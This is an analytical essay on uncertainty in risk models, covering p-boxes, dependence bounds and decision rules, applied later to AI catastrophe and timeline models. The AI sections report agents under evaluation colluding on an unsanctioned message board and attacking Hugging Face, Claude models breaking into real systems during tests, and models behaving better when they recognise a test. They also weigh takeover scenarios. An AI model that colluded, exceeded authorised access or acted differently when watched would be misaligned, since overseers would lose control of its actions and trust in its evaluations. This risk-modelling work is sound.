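Ferson's argument assumes that probabilities in a risk analysis should be frequencies, an assumption he admitted was controversial. He accepted that a uniform distribution may be reasonable if A and B are single unknown numbers and the 2.6% only expresses somebody's belief. But he doubted that an analyst's beliefs, as opposed to the evidence behind them, belong in a public health decision. Most probability theorists would reject his premise, but the practical worry does not depend on it, because a reader who sees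 2.6% in a risk assessment will probably take it for a frequency.

### Building a probability box

Assessors often know more about an input than its range, but not enough to specify its distribution. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of cumulative curves that enclose every cumulative distribution compatible with what is known. If the assessor knows only the limits, the box is a rectangle, and the uniform distribution is its diagonal, one of many distributions the box encloses.

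In the contaminated plots example, the contaminated share of a plot lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.1. If q is the chance that the share is at least 0.5, plots that are at least half contaminated contribute at least 0.5 × q to the mean. So 0.5 × q cannot exceed 0.1, and q cannot exceed 20% (Markov's inequality). The chance would be exactly 20% if a fifth of the plots were half contaminated and the rest were clean, and zero if every plot had a share of 0.1. Maximum entropy gives 0.7% from the same information.

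Ferson and colleagues give the general formulas. For a quantity between a and b with mean m, the cumulative probability at x is at most (b − m) ÷ (b − x) when x is below the mean, and at least (x − m) ÷ (x − a) when x is above it. Further knowledge narrows the box:

| What the assessor knows about the contaminated share | Chance that it is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|
| It lies between 0 and 1 | 0 to 100% |
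| Its mean is also 0.1 | 0 to 20% |
| Its mean is 0.1 and its density never rises as the share increases | 0 to 10% |
| Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.1 | 0 to 5.9% |

A box can also come from an expert's percentiles. The pump expert gave 0.1%, 1% and 10% as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the yearly failure probability. Placing the probability in each interval at its lower end gives the smallest possible mean, and placing it at the upper end gives the largest. The chance that the pump fails next year is therefore between 1.0% and 10%. The three curves fitted to the same answers gave 2.5%, 2.7% and 5.5%, which span only about a third of that range.

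To build a box from a sample, Ferson and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limits. With ten observations the box is very wide, and up to 41% of the values may lie above the highest observation. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a later report for Sandia National Laboratories, collects the most useful ways to build boxes and to merge boxes from conflicting sources.

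A box can contain curves that contradict what the assessor knows. The right-hand edge of the box for the plots is a distribution with a mean of 0.33, although the assessor knows that the mean is 0.1. A program that keeps only the box loses that information and produces wider results than necessary.

### Combining boxes

Suppose the assessor also learns that the median of A is 0.3 and the median of B is 0.4. Half of A's values then lie between 0.2 and 0.3 and half between 0.3 and 0.4, and similarly for B. This gives four combinations:

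| | B from 0.3 to 0.4 | B from 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A from 0.2 to 0.3 | Product from 0.06 to 0.12 | Product from 0.08 to 0.15 |
| A from 0.3 to 0.4 | Product from 0.09 to 0.16 | Product from 0.12 to 0.20 |

If A and B are independent, each combination has a probability of 25%. Only the last combination can exceed 0.18, so the chance of exceeding 0.18 is between 0 and 25%. If the assessor does not know how A and B are related, the four probabilities are unknown, but each row and each column must still total 50%. The last combination can then have any probability from 0 to 50%, so the chance of exceeding 0.18 is between 0 and 50%. Software does the same calculation with many thinner slices.

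The second calculation uses a rule from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If two events have probabilities p and q, the chance of both is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least the larger of p + q − 1 and zero. Suppose a pump and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing in a year. The chance that both fail is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but may be as high as 1% if they share a cause.

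Ferson's example with continuous quantities has two lognormal inputs with medians of 2 and 5. The chance that their product exceeds 14 is 6.5% if the inputs are independent and anywhere from 0 to 25% if their dependence is unknown. Varying the correlation from −1 to 1, as many analysts do in such cases, does not reach the worst case. Perfect positive correlation gives only 13%, because it pairs the highest values of one input with the highest of the other, where the product is far above 14. Pairing very high values with moderately high ones puts more of the products just above 14.

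An analysis can also combine boxes with ordinary distributions. Suppose A lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and B is lognormal with a median of 5. A Monte Carlo analysis that treats A as uniform gives about a 15% chance that A × B is below 1. But A might always be 0.2, in which case the chance is 50%. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) describes a faster way to do these mixed calculations for engineering structures that change over time.

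*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies the method to an example in which an inspector tests ten animals before admitting an imported herd. The infection rate had a known range and median, the cost of an outbreak had a known range and mean, and the test's accuracy had ordinary distributions. With all inputs independent, the chance of a loss above 3 million was between 0 and 47.7%. Across ten other assumptions about dependence, the upper limit never exceeded 52.5%. The missing distributions clearly matter much more in this example than dependence, the effect Iskandar stresses.

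The number of combinations in these calculations grows quickly with the number of inputs, and 20 inputs with five slices each make about 95 trillion. The bounds may also be too wide if an input appears in the formula more than once. Applying interval arithmetic directly to A ÷ (A + B) gives a range of 0.22 to 0.80, because it allows A to be 0.2 in one place and 0.4 in the other. Rewriting the formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ A) gives the correct range, 0.29 to 0.57.

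### Scenarios

Participants at EPA's 1998 workshop suggested a simpler approach for cases where nobody can reasonably give an input a distribution, or where the tail of an important input is hard to estimate. The assessor can fix that input at several stated values and report each result separately. One expert thought that neither an empirical nor a fitted distribution was useful when it required extrapolating far into the tails.

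Scenarios suit the town's tap water because the share of residents with a dose above 0.70 ranged from practically zero to about 8%, depending on the concentration in the well. Reporting the share for each concentration shows readers how much the result depends on it.

Several experts also wanted to treat unusual cases as scenarios instead of stretching a distribution to include them. They mentioned children who habitually eat soil, surges in a plant's releases and, at the low end, houses so airtight that the air hardly changes. Another participant complained that the discussion of scenarios was straying from the question of how to adjust unrepresentative data. Someone replied that if a different scenario changes the result, somebody needs to collect more data.

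The workshop also recommended checking whether the decision changes under a range of plausible adjustments to the inputs. One way to do this without new software is to run the model with several plausible distributions. However, the range of results doesn't bound the true answer. The five distributions tried earlier for the contaminated plots put the chance of a share above 0.5 at no more than 10%, but it could be as high as 20% given only the mean. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of inputs, since three candidate distributions for each of ten inputs make 59,049 combinations.

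Checking only the extreme distributions in a set may miss the most extreme results. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) calculated the expected gain from resolving all uncertainty before making a decision. This gain was at most £349 under each of the distributions that defined the set, but £514 under a mixture of them.

### Bounds that are too wide, and bounds that are guesses

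Whether bounds are narrow enough to be useful depends on the decision. The most common complaint about them is that they are too wide to guide anyone, and an inspector who hears that the chance of a large loss is between 0 and 47.7% has not learned much. But if harm begins at 0.25, a product between 0.06 and 0.2 is safe, and the assessor can conclude this without a distribution. If harm begins at 0.18, the same bounds don't show whether the product is safe. A uniform distribution would appear to settle the question, but only because of an assumption that the assessor could have made differently.

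A harder objection to answer is that the bounds are themselves guesses. Ferson and colleagues describe their results as guaranteed, but the guarantee holds only if the model is right and the input bounds contain the true values, which guessed ranges often don't. If the mean contaminated share could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the chance of reaching 0.5 could be as high as 40%, not 20%. Ferson and colleagues advise using confidence intervals for limits and means that come from data. This helps, but it replaces the guarantee with a level of confidence.

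This is a reason to prefer a long-tailed distribution to fixed bounds when the assessor has no idea what the quantity's limits are. Uniform and triangular distributions do not avoid the problem, because they rely on the same limits and also assume a shape. The assessor can also widen the bounds, but then the first objection applies again.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

A p-box is one example of imprecise probability, in which a set of distributions represents what someone knows. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) uses dice to explain why a set may be better than a single distribution. The dice have different probabilities of landing on each face, and nobody knows which die is being rolled. A single probability for the outcome mixes the randomness of the roll with ignorance about which die it is.

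With a set of distributions, each option has a range of expected costs, so the rule "choose the option with the lowest expected cost" may not select any option. Suppose an official must decide what to do about the contaminated plots. Only plots that are at least half contaminated cause harm, and the chance p that a plot is this contaminated is between 0 and 20%. The costs are invented and are in thousands of dollars per plot.

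| Option | Expected cost | Lowest | Highest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the plots | 1,000p | 0 | 200 | 130 |
| Inspect quickly, finding 40% of the bad plots | 10 + 720p | 10 | 154 | 84 |
| Inspect fully, finding all of them | 20 + 300p | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Treat every plot at once | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Regret is the difference between an option's expected cost and that of the best option for the same p.

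Some rules only remove bad options. Under interval dominance, the official drops an option if its lowest cost is above another option's highest cost, but this removes none of the four options here. Under maximality, the official drops an option if one particular alternative is cheaper for every p in the set, which also removes none. Under E-admissibility, the official keeps only options that are best for at least one p. This removes the quick inspection, because ignoring the plots is cheaper than it when p is below 3.6% and a full inspection is cheaper than it when p is above 2.4%.

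Other rules lead to a single choice. Under Γ-maximin, the official chooses the option with the best worst case, which is treating every plot. Under minimax regret, the official chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is the full inspection. The official could also compare weighted averages of each option's lowest and highest costs, and equal weights favour the full inspection too. Someone who used the maximum-entropy figure of 0.7% would ignore the plots.

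The official's choice therefore depends on the rule, and no evidence about the plots can show which rule is right. Iskandar thinks Γ-maximin suits a regulator who wants a conclusion that holds under every distribution compatible with the evidence, but warns that it can be very conservative when the set of such distributions is broad. Here Γ-maximin means spending 70 on every plot because p might be 20%, even though p might equally be zero. Minimax regret seems more sensible here, since a full inspection never costs more than 20 over the best choice.

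Γ-maximin can also lead to oddly large research budgets. In another of Iskandar's examples, there are two possible states and two actions. One action gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. If nothing is known about the states, either action might lose 1, while someone who learned the state first would always gain 1. Under Γ-maximin the information is therefore worth 2, although it is worth at most 1 under any single distribution. The excess disappears if the decision-maker may toss a coin to choose between the actions.

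Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, starts from the options instead of the probabilities. The analyst tests each option under a large number of combinations of assumptions, looks for the conditions in which it does badly, and then revises it or adds new options. For the plots, the analyst would find that ignoring them is the best choice only when p is below 2.9%. The official can then focus on whether p is below that value. If p were 2.9%, a random survey of 100 plots would have only about a 5% chance of finding no bad ones, so finding none would be fairly good evidence for leaving the plots alone.

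The method still depends on which combinations the analyst tries. Some analysts report the percentage of runs in which an option succeeds, and readers may mistake that percentage for a probability. It can be read that way only if every combination is equally likely, which amounts to assuming a uniform distribution.

### Learning that widens the bounds

Evidence usually narrows a set of probabilities. The standard rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update each distribution in the set separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses sets of starting distributions to judge whether a small collection of test scenarios resembles the conditions an autonomous system will face. Each starting distribution has a mean and a strength, and the strength works like a number of imaginary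 observations.

The same idea applies to an unknown failure probability. With a strength of 2 and a mean anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance of failure on the next trial is between 0 and 17% after ten trials without a failure, and between 0 and 2% after a hundred. The strength is a judgment, and a larger value makes the bounds narrow more slowly.

Learning can also widen the bounds on a probability, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight, so the chance of heads is 1/2. The assessor knows nothing about whether a certain well is contaminated, and lets the chance that it is, x, be anything from 0 to 1. The friend has seen both the coin and the well's test result, and says that either the coin is heads and the well is contaminated, or the coin is tails and the well is clean. The chance of heads is now x, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. If the friend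 had instead paired heads with a clean well and tails with a contaminated one, the chance of heads would be 1 − x, which has the same range.

Bradley's doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty defends sets of probabilities against this objection. A reasonable defence is that the friend's report links the coin to the well, about which the assessor knows nothing, so the new ignorance about the coin is genuine. Dilation can't happen when the evidence is known to be independent of the event.

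It can still be costly. Before hearing the friend, the assessor would accept a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, which is worth 50 cents on average. Afterwards, an assessor who looks only at the worst case refuses the bet, whatever the friend said. The assessor would do better to decide beforehand to take the bet regardless, since that plan is worth 50 cents on average for every x. Iskandar evaluates whole plans like this one, and because a plan may ignore the information, free information cannot lower the guaranteed value of the best plan. The assessor must, however, keep to the plan after the bounds have widened.

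### The Bayesian objection

The philosopher Adam Elga similarly argues that rational people must have precise probabilities. Suppose someone is offered two bets on a hypothesis, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise probability will accept at least one, because the first is favourable if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. Someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

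Chandler and others have disputed the argument. Planning helps here too, because taking both bets beats refusing both under every probability in the set. But a person who has already refused the first bet must decide on the second by itself, and most of the decision rules allow a second refusal. Users of imprecise probabilities therefore need to consider related decisions together, which is practical for an agency that sets one policy for many sites but less so for one that decides site by site.

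The objection shows that imprecision has a drawback, but not which precise number the assessor should use. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, points out that reflection cannot make up for missing information. An assessor who picks 45% to avoid Elga's trap has no more evidence than before.

A contributor to the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* would first try a single probability with a note of how easily it might change. For the contaminated plots, the assessor could write "0.7%, but possibly as high as 20%". This is easier to put into a Monte Carlo program than a set of distributions. The official deciding whether to inspect the plots would still need the second number, because 0.7% alone would favor ignoring them.

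## The inputs of AI catastrophe models and the evidence behind them

No AI catastrophe has happened, so modellers have no past cases to study, but a model that computes the probability of one still needs a value or a distribution for every input. Modellers have taken these inputs from measurements, other fields and their own judgment, often combining these sources in one model.

Models of AI catastrophe are still fairly rare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative. Researchers write increasingly detailed scenarios but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them. Modellers who do use numbers choose them in very different ways.

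### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the question of whether AI systems' pursuit of power will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070 into six premises. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy, and can make plans and understand their own situation. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

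| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
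| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith, a philosopher, chose all six numbers by judgment after a long discussion of each premise. Each is a single number, so there are no distributions to simulate. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, about twice the product of the six. He gave figures mainly because he thought they would communicate his best guess better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and would make disagreement more productive.

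Carlsmith also noted that, in this format, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the estimate tends to fall as the number of premises grows. Six premises at 90% each give 53%. Splitting each premise into two and giving every half 90% lowers the estimate to 28%, although the argument has not changed. He regarded estimates made this way as lower bounds, though, because a catastrophe can happen without all six premises being true.

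*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later examined the evidence on the separate premises. It restated them as narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. It called the evidence concerning but inconclusive, and found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals.

### A timelines model with sampled inputs

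The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, models when AI will reach certain levels of ability. The date its model produces is an input to any calculation of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including Carlsmith's, though the model does not compute that chance itself. The model is also a useful case because the group publishes its reasons for many of the inputs.

One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the model used time horizons to predict when this milestone would arrive. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, given as the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures these horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its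 forecasters' median for the doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, and lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The doubling time is based on years of measurements, but no measurement supports the required horizon, and the forecasters were unsure that any finite horizon would be enough.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added other methods. They preferred one that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a constant rate, so

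months until an Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide and D is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5. That means 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

There was some evidence for today's uplift, but it conflicted. A METR experiment had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey at the AI company Anthropic, employees' estimates averaged 4. The doubling time came from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Correcting for one unusually strong model gave about 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to 5 partly out of respect for two colleagues' opinions. The uplift of an Automated Coder was based on the full model's median of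 32, then reduced by judgment.

The formula shows how much these choices matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of an Automated Coder is 32 | September 2028 |

The full model has many more inputs and samples their distributions, which each author sets separately. The authors then adjust the results for anything they think the model leaves out. Their final distributions in August were:

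| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and have seen the same evidence. They nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart.

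Three months later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

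To update the input distributions, they drew inputs from the old ones, ran the model, and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The inputs of those runs serve as the updated distributions, a form of Bayesian updating by simulation. But even Kokotajlo's distributions, the most aggressive of the set, had given less than a 4% chance to a factor of 1.7 or more by November, so few runs would reach that level, and those runs need unusual combinations of inputs. The updated forecast therefore depends heavily on the tails of the original distributions, for which the forecasters had the least evidence.

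The filtered runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. The median moved later when runs also had to have a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues looked for the inputs or equations that had made the model too slow but reached no strong conclusion. They all now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

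### A cyberattack model with elicited distributions

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, come closest to the methods in EPA's guidance. The research group SaferAI led the work, which covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, the model calculates

yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

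The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities that the attacker completes each necessary step.

The modellers first set every input for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They took the baseline values from historical frequencies, case studies and reports by governments and security companies. Much of the data was two or three years old, which was an advantage because few attackers used AI then. One specialist reviewed each of the nine models.

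To estimate what AI adds, the modellers recruited nine cybersecurity experts for a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, discuss their differences and estimate again. The questions linked each input to a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. For example, an expert might estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with help from an AI that can solve a particular hacking problem. The experts gave a central value and a confidence interval for each answer, and the modellers fitted a distribution to it. They then ran a Monte Carlo analysis for each expert and mixed the results, much as in linear pooling.

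The experts' estimates varied far more for numbers of attackers, numbers of attacks and damage than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Their estimates also varied more as the benchmark problem got harder, so the distributions were widest for the most capable AI.

The nine experts assessed only one of the nine attacks. For the other eight, the modellers prompted language models to answer as experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. On the attack that both groups assessed, the language models gave similar probabilities to the human experts but lower estimates of most quantities, and they expressed less uncertainty despite having no more evidence. The widths of the input distributions for the other eight attacks come from these language models.

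Some inputs were also poorly linked to the benchmark. The modellers found no suitable test of social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they used scores on hacking problems instead. They advised against using their exact numbers for decisions and published them so that other experts could identify points of disagreement.

### Inputs that somebody has measured

The best-documented input is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI six times, fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and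 colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour.

Two recent reanalyses suggest that METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more secure than its estimates of the horizons' lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the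 logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A modeller who extrapolates a straight line through that region treats the two improvements as equally difficult.

A bigger concern is that METR's time horizons may not measure what the model needs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most work depends on context and on other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, those gaps are equal to about a year and a half of progress, or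 more if, as Naam argues, real work improves more slowly than test scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Benchmark tasks are surrogate data for real work, and in this case they fairly clearly overstate how well AI models do it.

The acceleration at Anthropic is harder for others to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Even a precise figure for the acceleration would leave some inputs uncertain, because it would measure the combined effect of several stages. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research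 effort, and more effort produces better AI. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration has to conclude that research effort improves AI more than they thought. Davidson strongly revised the estimate for the first stage but only slightly revised the second, because a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

Incident counts are also measurements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the OECD's record of AI incidents and hazards from January 2020 to August 2026, and describes misuse as frequent and growing rapidly. The count can rise because AI causes more harm, because more people use AI, or because reporters pay more attention. To calculate a rate, the modeller also needs to know how many times AI was used without an incident.

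Probabilities can be difficult to estimate from AI incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. That percentage is not the chance that a single agent would attack, because the agents could influence one another. Statistically, they may be closer to one observation than to 1,200.

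Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To calculate a rate, one would divide the four incidents by the number of tests in which a model had a similar opportunity. Because the models had hacking tasks, the rate would probably be too high for models doing ordinary office work. It could be too low for models that behave better when they recognise a test. The incidents are evidence about whether AI systems take unauthorised actions, but much weaker evidence about whether such actions could grow to a trillion dollars of damage.

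### Inputs with only surrogates

Engineers have long estimated the chance of accidents that have never happened. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke the failure of a nuclear reactor into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This works because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI. Reactor designs also stay in service for decades, while a failure rate for one AI model may be out of date within months. Finally, an AI system, unlike a valve, may behave well only when it is observed. Accident rates from engineering would understate the risk from such a system, but it is unclear whether the other differences would make those rates too high or too low.

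Past extinctions could provide a base rate for human extinction. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction had been 1 in 100,000, they would have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long, so the true rate from natural causes was probably lower. But advanced AI did not exist during that time, so this estimate covers only other hazards.

The extinctions that humans caused are a closer match, because a more capable species displaced less capable ones. But those species had not designed humans, could not study them beforehand and could not switch them off, so their record may overstate the danger AI poses to people. It may also understate that danger, since humans spread over thousands of years and an AI can copy itself in minutes, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

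Coups and conquests are surrogates for the step in which a misaligned AI takes power from humanity. They show that a small group can sometimes defeat a much larger one. But human conquerors need sleep, followers and people to rule, and none has ever disempowered everyone. Coups seize only one government, usually with help from part of its army. That suggests their success rate is too high for a takeover of the whole world, but an AI's possible advantages in speed and number suggest it is too low. The historical record is also biased, because plots that failed early often left no trace.

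Cyberattacks have much better surrogates. The attacks in SaferAI's baseline hit the same kinds of companies that AI-assisted attackers would target, and investigators recorded the losses in the same units. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity panels, which can consult decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, with panels on biological attacks, which have to reason about events that have not occurred.

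### Inputs with judgment alone

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes loss-of-control scenarios as unprecedented by definition and concludes that early models must rely heavily on expert judgment. The clearest example of an input that depends on such judgment is the probability that a misaligned system would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. Carlsmith assigned 40% to roughly this step. Raising it to 80% would double the final probability, and no existing data could rule out either value.

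Surveys usually ask about the final outcome instead of the separate steps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. The median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Cooke and colleagues distinguish open surveys like this one from structured elicitation, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on AI's effects on society.

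The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more structured exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in relevant fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

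According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The two groups differed by a factor of about eight, and months of debate hardly brought them closer.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have been resolved, with the outcomes of 38 out of 172 questions known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered topics including renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

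Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a probability of about 2%, and experts about 9%, to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025.

Forecasts over shorter periods have also tended to be too low, though not always. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November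 METR reported 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, which is slightly above her median and well within her 20th to 80th percentile range.

The acceleration at Anthropic surprised more people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, compared with METR's estimate of about 2. Lifland and colleagues erred in the other direction. In August, they found that progress had run at 70 to 90% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

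These results give forecasters some feedback about how fast AI improves, which a modeller could use to widen or shift the distribution for that input. None of the tournament's 38 resolved questions tested what happens after a capable system turns against people, so forecasters get almost no feedback on that. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is therefore a reason to doubt their 0.38% estimate only to the extent that they based it on expecting slow progress.

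## Whether any of these methods can justify the inputs of an AI catastrophe model

A sceptic could argue against AI catastrophe models like this:

1. An input to a model used for regulation must rest on data, a mechanism or documented judgment.
2. The inputs that decide the result of an AI catastrophe model have no outcome data and no tested mechanism behind them.
3. Default distributions, such as the uniform, reflect the analyst's choice of scale, limits and number of steps.
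4. Nobody can score experts' judgments about AI catastrophe on similar cases.
5. So no method gives a probability that is fit for policy.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by deducing the probability from a reliable theory, or by pointing to a good forecasting record. They think all three fail for existential risk from AI. They object only to governments basing policy on such forecasts, not to researchers and companies making them.

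### What counts as support

The demand for data, a mechanism or documented judgment is close to EPA's 1997 policy, which refers to "adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". Some politicians want stronger evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes members of Congress from California and the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, who opposed an AI safety bill partly because nobody had observed the harms it aimed to prevent. A government that required observed harm could hardly ever act against an unprecedented disaster, because the first conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late.

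Allowing documented judgment avoids that problem but weakens the requirement, since anyone can document a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask for more than documentation when a policy is costly or limits what people may do. In their view, a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing open AI models owes them an explanation of the probability behind the decision, which an expert's unexplained estimate of 10% doesn't provide.

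But permitting a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people because somebody believes, perhaps just as controversially, that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, which is a position on legitimate government that evidence about AI can't settle. Both sides can probably accept the milder requirement, so the argument depends on what support AI modellers have.

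### Data and mechanisms

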